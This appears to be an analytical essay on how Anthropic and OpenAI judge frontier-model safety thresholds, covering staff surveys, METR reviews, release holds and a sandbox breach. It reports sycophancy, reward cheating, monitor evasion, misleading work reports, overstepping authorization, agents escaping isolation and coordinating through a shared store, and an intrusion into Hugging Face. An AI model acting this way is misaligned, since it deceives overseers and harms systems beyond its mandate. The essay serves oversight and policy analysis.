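Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document that contains its capability thresholds, in September 2023. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025), staff reported their tests to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who together decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The chief executive is Dario Amodei, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) names another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as the responsible scaling officer.

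Amodei and McCandlish are AI researchers, so they can follow the evidence far better than Boeing's directors could follow MCAS, but they also helped found the company that wants to sell the model.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic promised in its early policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

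In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, but promises to follow them if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

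As a result, less depends on the judgment that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the early policy, an engineer who said so could in principle have stopped the company. Under version 3, the same finding mostly leads to more security work, monitoring and reporting. Staff may find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous if doing so doesn't halt their employer's main product, but the admission also protects the public less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the dropped commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

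Version 3 gave outsiders a larger role. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports that assess the overall danger from its models, not just their abilities. It aims to have independent experts review these reports. For models past the AI research threshold, it plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" party.

### Tests that every model passes

Until 2026 the research threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company tested for it with easier tasks, such as speeding up a piece of low-level code, training a small language model, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move and writing a compiler. A model that failed these tasks could not replace a researcher, but if it passed, the tests could not show whether it had reached the threshold.

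Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, came close to or passed many of the evaluation thresholds. Three months later Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". In one task it sped up a program 427-fold, according to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours.

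Anthropic could have written harder tests, or assumed the model had crossed the threshold until somebody showed otherwise. It did something like the latter for biological weapons in May 2025, when it gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards without being sure the model needed them. With Opus 4.6 it went part of the way. It wrote a report on whether the model might sabotage its work, which its policy would have required past the threshold, but it judged, mainly by asking staff, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

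### Eighteen people, then sixteen

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. None thought the model could completely do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer working remotely, although two said it was close, with caveats. They estimated that it raised their productivity by a median of 100% and a mean of 220%.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 people, who estimated productivity gains between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), which quotes the system card. The mean was a third lower than for the older model, although Opus 4.6 was better. The drop probably reflects a few extreme answers in small groups more than any difference between the models.

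The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants did not choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

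Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined this evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%, which is not a low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any number.

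The survey's title and opening line stated that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and the heading above the key question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers were alarming, which could correct some false alarms but no false reassurances. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but one of them never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. METR therefore objected to the claim about "none of the participants", and it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

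Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one heavy user in ten has found a way to make the model a real substitute for a junior colleague, a random group of 16 heavy users would include none of them about 19% of the time. When the question is what a model can do at its best, one well-founded yes may be stronger evidence than 15 noes from people who haven't managed it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. The absence of such reports could not have supported the decision to release the model, because that evidence came afterward. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but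 that its process was "breaking down" and might not get the next decision right.

METR was less independent than it wanted to be. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication of the whole review, though Anthropic did not do so and removed nothing from it.

### Do people know how much AI helps them?

METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, because other programmers had misjudged how AI affected their speed. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

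The tools have improved since then. In a follow-up METR described in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. So the trials no longer give a clean measurement either, and the original result on speed is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is the finding relevant to Anthropic's surveys.

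The developers had overrated the AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would be too quick to say a model had crossed the threshold, which is the safer error. But staff also had to guess what the model could do with better tools that did not yet exist. METR was especially sceptical of such guesses from people who had not used the model for long.

METR recommended tracking records, such as how efficiently the company trains models and what it spends on research, instead of relying on impressions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several such measures, including capital's share of research spending, which should rise if computers replace researchers. Only the companies have most of these records. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes outsiders as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary"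 releases of information.

### A new threshold and an index that Claude rates

METR also objected to the survey because a model that couldn't replace a researcher might still do all the programming and analysis while people chose the direction, and that alone could speed up AI progress enormously. Version 3.4 of the policy covers this possibility. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

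The normal rate of progress is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power that goes into a model by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough to double the rate, because researchers also wait for computers.

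In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up from AI at 1.5 times or more, but less than double, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI).

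The same month, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The index is more systematic than asking 16 colleagues, but it does not measure speed. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

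Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model can read far more records of work than a person can, and it has no salary or shares to influence its ratings. But it might miss the same things as the model whose work it is rating, since both were trained with the same methods, and Goldman's point about dependent opinions applies to models too. In version 3.4, Anthropic warns of a worse possibility, that past this threshold AI systems may be able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment. People outside the research teams could check the index by rating a random sample of the same work.

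### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and read internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

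Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

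Staff gave a much higher number for themselves in informal polls on the company's chat system. They reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but both figures could be right. If staff could speed up work that took 55% of a project's time, and the rest went on things like waiting for training runs, doing that work 12 times faster would make the whole project about twice as fast.

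METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with the private version. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

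Anthropic's staff and METR barely disagreed on the numbers, but they did disagree about what to tell the public. "Less than two" was true of the central estimate, 1.97, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the real figure was above or below two. A reader of the public report would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own researchers did.

Few people can check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks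 worse. His safety argument is reasonable, but it also supports keeping trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

METR handled this roughly as Barrett and colleagues recommend. It listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss and marked which conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know which conclusions they must take on trust. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

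### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It did so in the documents it had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it expected it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

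A day before the last filing, Anthropic judged in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The filing is compatible with this judgment because it concerns a trend rather than a single model. Acting on a forecast also makes sense, since benchmark scores show progress only after the research behind it is finished. But the decision then rests on evidence that is even harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research, and it kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

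Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The 2 November filing came before METR published its report, but METR had already been asking Anthropic's researchers about acceleration for almost three months, so its questions may have mattered more than its report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the policy and her colleagues' findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

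Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to collecting logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats from staff or its models. It also has to pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' goals systematically, and try to be better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, but it does not have to stop development.

### The two weapons thresholds

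For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has judged that its models have reached the lower of two thresholds but not the higher. The lower one covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one covers models that could let a well-funded team create new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without the help it would otherwise need from one of a few hundred specialists.

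At the lower threshold, Anthropic is cautious and "treats" Opus 5 as having these abilities, without requiring proof that a science graduate could build a weapon with the model's help. If this is a mistake, some biologists have harmless questions refused.

Doubt has the opposite effect at the higher threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Researchers can recruit novices to test whether a model helps them, but it is far harder to test whether a model can replace one of a few hundred specialists. Researchers also cannot build the weapon to complete the experiment, so the decision has to depend heavily on what a few experts think.

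Less depends on this decision than the definitions suggest. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to keep even well-funded attackers from stealing a model past the higher threshold. Under its own, more modest plan, it would apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers about them.

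METR's agreement with Anthropic does not extend to these decisions. Its review of the February risk report left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR said it lacks the expertise to judge them.

### Holding models back

Anthropic's most expensive release decision of early 2026, to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, had little to do with its thresholds. The model was still restricted when Opus 4.7 came out that month, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations that could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, although OpenAI's framework has one for it. Anthropic's leaders therefore decided that wide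 access would be a mistake without overriding anyone's finding about a threshold.

Outsiders could check part of the evidence for this decision. If a model finds a vulnerability in a program, the program's maintainers can check whether it is real, but nobody can verify in the same way a colleague's opinion that a model isn't yet as good as a junior researcher. Amodei has cited the delay as proof that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that choices like this one were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

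In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, automatic filters that detect attempts to use the model for hacking. Anthropic was then relying on its staff's judgment that the filters worked, as well as their judgment of what the model could do.

By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei gave his reasons in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and used the time to find and fix more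 than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The waiting period addresses internal deployment, which a pause on public releases misses. Internal deployment is what matters for the research threshold, because a model starts to speed up research on the day Anthropic's staff can use it. The company had been using unreleased models internally while METR was there.

Nine months after Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy, Amodei described the training delay as a way to hold the company to a higher standard. He did not attribute it to any incident or outside demand. He has also promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, so Anthropic itself decides when the delay ends.

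## OpenAI: GPT-4o released, GPT-6.1 Astra held back

At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company has put in writing how much weight the group's advice carries. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, after staff raised concerns about how it behaved.

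### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023 along with the first Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), a team of testers would report to the group and to the company's leaders, and the board could veto the leaders' decisions.

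The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards. A Critical model also needs them during development.

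Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the group, which either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

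The Safeguards Report resembles a safety case, but OpenAI does not claim to have reached that standard. In September 2026 the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The 2025 version gave the group's judgment more weight. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after staff had added safeguards. OpenAI later called rerunning the capability tests on a model with safeguards a flawed approach. The group now decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which cannot be determined from a single score.

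But the group only advises. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the recommendation, so outsiders may never learn that a leader overruled the group, whereas they did learn that Marks had overruled the FDA's reviewers.

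### Who should have the last word

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven outside experts gave OpenAI a C overall, the second-highest grade among nine companies, and a C for governance.

One argument for leaving the decision with executives is accountability. The board can dismiss a chief executive who releases a dangerous model, and the public knows whom to blame. A staff committee can spread the blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. Its members also have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear, just as the FDA's statisticians have none on how much a patient should value another year of being able to climb stairs. A formal veto might also change little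 while leadership appoints the members, since a chief executive who disliked their decisions could replace them within a year.

These are better reasons for letting executives refuse a release than for letting them insist on one. OpenAI could require both the executives and the group to approve each release, so that executives could be more cautious than the group but not less. The chief executive would still answer for every model the company released, and the board could still break a deadlock. This rule would sometimes delay a safe model because the group was mistaken, and it would work only if the group's members had longer terms and some protection from dismissal.

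OpenAI's more recent wording points the other way. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. If review is optional, someone other than the group chooses what it sees. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing the evidence on every release the framework covers. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases, one of the few matters on which it has the final say.

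This may be loose wording in a post for the general public. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the document by August, so the group's duties may be changing.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

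OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025, nine days after the date on the new framework. On 2 May, it published its account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It now thinks this new signal weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model agreed with users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

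Before the launch, the automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some of the experienced staff who tested the model by talking to it said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the new version based on the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

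By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because it hosts the model on its own servers, but the rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

The user trial could not have detected the model's flattery. People often like flattery, so they would probably have approved of a flattering model at least as often as an honest one. By Goldman's measure, their approval was therefore no evidence that the model did not flatter them, and a larger trial would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

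The testers' unease was some evidence that the update was bad. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 15% of good ones, and one update in ten is bad. Their unease raises the chance that this one is bad from 10% to about 31%. The update is still probably fine, but postponing it for a week to find out what bothered them would have done little harm. Experts often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and a company that considers only measured results will ignore their concerns until they can explain them.

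OpenAI could launch the update without overruling the Safety Advisory Group because the framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. OpenAI had also just dropped persuasion, probably the category nearest to flattery, from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The doubts came from testers, whose opinion was one of several inputs, and OpenAI did not name whoever weighed those inputs.

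Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery and to let some users try updates early and comment on them.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, and on 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, made Astra the first model the company had placed at that level, and OpenAI began the release two days later.

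The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Both pauses also followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, so it can end a halt by writing a standard and judging that it has met that standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but its September announcement still linked to the 2025 update.

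The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. OpenAI plans to give vetted security specialists access with fewer restrictions.

A company can handle the risk of misuse this way because it can identify dangerous requests and refuse them. This does not work for a model that exceeds its instructions, because it could do so during any task, even a harmless one. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted that Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. Restricting its hacking features did not address this ability.

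### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

On Monday 28 September, 25 days after the GPT-6 Astra release began, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of a task and the user's authorization, or for telling the user what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

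Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, and the folder with the latest figures is locked. A lazy agent gives up at once. An agent that ignores its limits finds a colleague's password in an old email and opens the folder. If it then reports only that the sales figures are up to date, the user has no reason to check how it got them. Training a model to persist can make both useful and harmful persistence more common.

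According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised. By that account, the leadership accepted its internal experts' judgment, and someone responsible for safety explained the decision publicly.

OpenAI did not publish the test results or the pass mark. It also did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model, what the group recommended if it did, or whether anyone argued for release. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how OpenAI makes such choices, and independent oversight of them. In November OpenAI admitted embedded assessors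 from outside organisations, and those organisations may eventually provide some of this oversight.

It is also unclear whether the decision followed the Preparedness Framework. The framework offers a suitable ground for it, because a Safeguards Report can include the claim that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones, and OpenAI lists lying to the user as evidence against that claim. But the framework is about severe harm, and an agent that opens the wrong folder does far less harm than that. Jain may have been applying a separate, stricter standard for ordinary products.

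Without figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, or whether OpenAI had raised its standard. OpenAI had advertised at launch that GPT-6 Astra respected the limits of a task better and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on similar points. If GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly better than its predecessor but fell short of a higher standard, holding it back left customers with the worse model.

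The decision suited OpenAI in other ways. The week before, it had disclosed that its agents had gone onto government websites without authorization. The day after, technology executives were due to meet President Trump. Customers missed an upgrade but could still buy the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. These circumstances don't make the safety concerns less real, but they make the case weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if holding back a model hurt it much more.

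The announcement also covered only public release. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press reported whether OpenAI's staff would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra, or the underlying model, for their own work. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause had a different cause from the decision to hold back Astra.

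OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

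GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse at reporting its work, so the company may have applied the same standard both times. But OpenAI's public explanation in September gave outsiders no way to check. Barez had warned that training a model until it passes the test that exposed a fault may not remove the cause.

### Staff who doubt the next models can be released

A week later, on 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. Researchers had not yet found reliable ways to control the most advanced systems. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

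The sources described two technical problems. More capable models are better at cheating to earn training rewards, even if this means getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but the newest models show less of it and sometimes give false explanations that satisfy their monitors. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some employees also feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

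In the replies that Axios published, the companies did not directly dispute the technical concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it could slow down or hold back a model even if that hurt the company. Neither announced a general halt to releases, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released another version of its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol model the day before.

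Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But concern extends beyond these sources. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the means to regulate the pace of AI development. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not ask for an immediate pause. On 22 November, Pachocki also argued for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until developers can control them reliably.

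A leader who wanted to defer to the internal experts would still have to decide which of them to follow. Those who expect a technical solution might support a release after more work, but the others would not support any release. The public knows only that some OpenAI staff disagree, whereas FDA reviewers signed objections that showed who disagreed with Marks and why.

### What withholding costs

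Staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, which is to offer the models only for certain business, scientific and mathematical uses. Everyone else would then have older, less capable systems than the company.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, argues that holding models back from the public could be worse than releasing them. If a company uses a model to do AI research, the model's faults can pass into its successors long before the public can use any of them. By the time a model is dangerous enough that its release could cause a catastrophe, it may be good enough at appearing safe to pass the tests, or the company may be under too much competitive pressure to delay the release. It is therefore better to intervene before the company starts using a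 model for its own research.

Delay also widens the gap between what a company has and what others know about. A few people gain more power, politicians and the public have less time to react, and outside researchers can't study the best models. Giving access to selected partners brings only some of the benefits of public release. The post tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It suggests releasing models close to automating AI research before using them for that purpose, the opposite of current practice.

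The post concedes that holding back a model probably reduces the risk of near-term misuse and gives defenders time to prepare. Public release also helps competitors speed up their research, which is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, according to the post. A delay might also slow later development, although in the post's view anyone who supports delay for this reason should say so.

The argument about misuse justifies restricting a model's hacking features, or keeping Mythos Preview from general release while organisations repaired their software. It is a weaker reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the problem was the model's own behaviour. An agent that exceeds its authority can do harm in a customer's accounts, but it may do more in its developer's research systems, where it could alter training code or the tests for the next model. Holding Astra back protected customers,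 but protecting OpenAI itself would also require limits on internal use.

A company that withholds its best model also loses sales while still paying to train the next one, and its rivals may not wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus in July that no company could afford to slow down alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Controlling a model that stays inside the company costs money as well. Since August, OpenAI has run automatic monitors over much of its internal work with tools, and its staff are expected to pause any activity that sets off a serious alert if they cannot rule out a real threat within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

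## The Hugging Face breach: when a company's assurances about its own tests fail

Keeping a model off the market protects outsiders only if its developer can contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain agents that were taking its internal hacking tests. The agents got online from an environment that staff had tried to seal off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

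### What staff assumed about the isolation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. Staff had switched off the filters that stop customers from hacking with OpenAI's models, so they could measure the most a model could do. That left isolation as the main protection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and should have had no contact with the internet or with other agents. But agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal store that had limited internet access.

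OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but its staff did not know about several flaws in the store's software that the agents later combined to escape. In its longer technical report, OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its "understanding of the threat at the time".

A trial in which no agent escapes is weaker evidence of containment if many more agents will run later. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an escape route, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 agents in a trial will find one, but a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 will. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents could also share what they found, so one escape opened the way for others. Isolating the agents from each other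 therefore mattered as much as isolating them from the internet, and the shared store undermined both.

### The signs that staff missed

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

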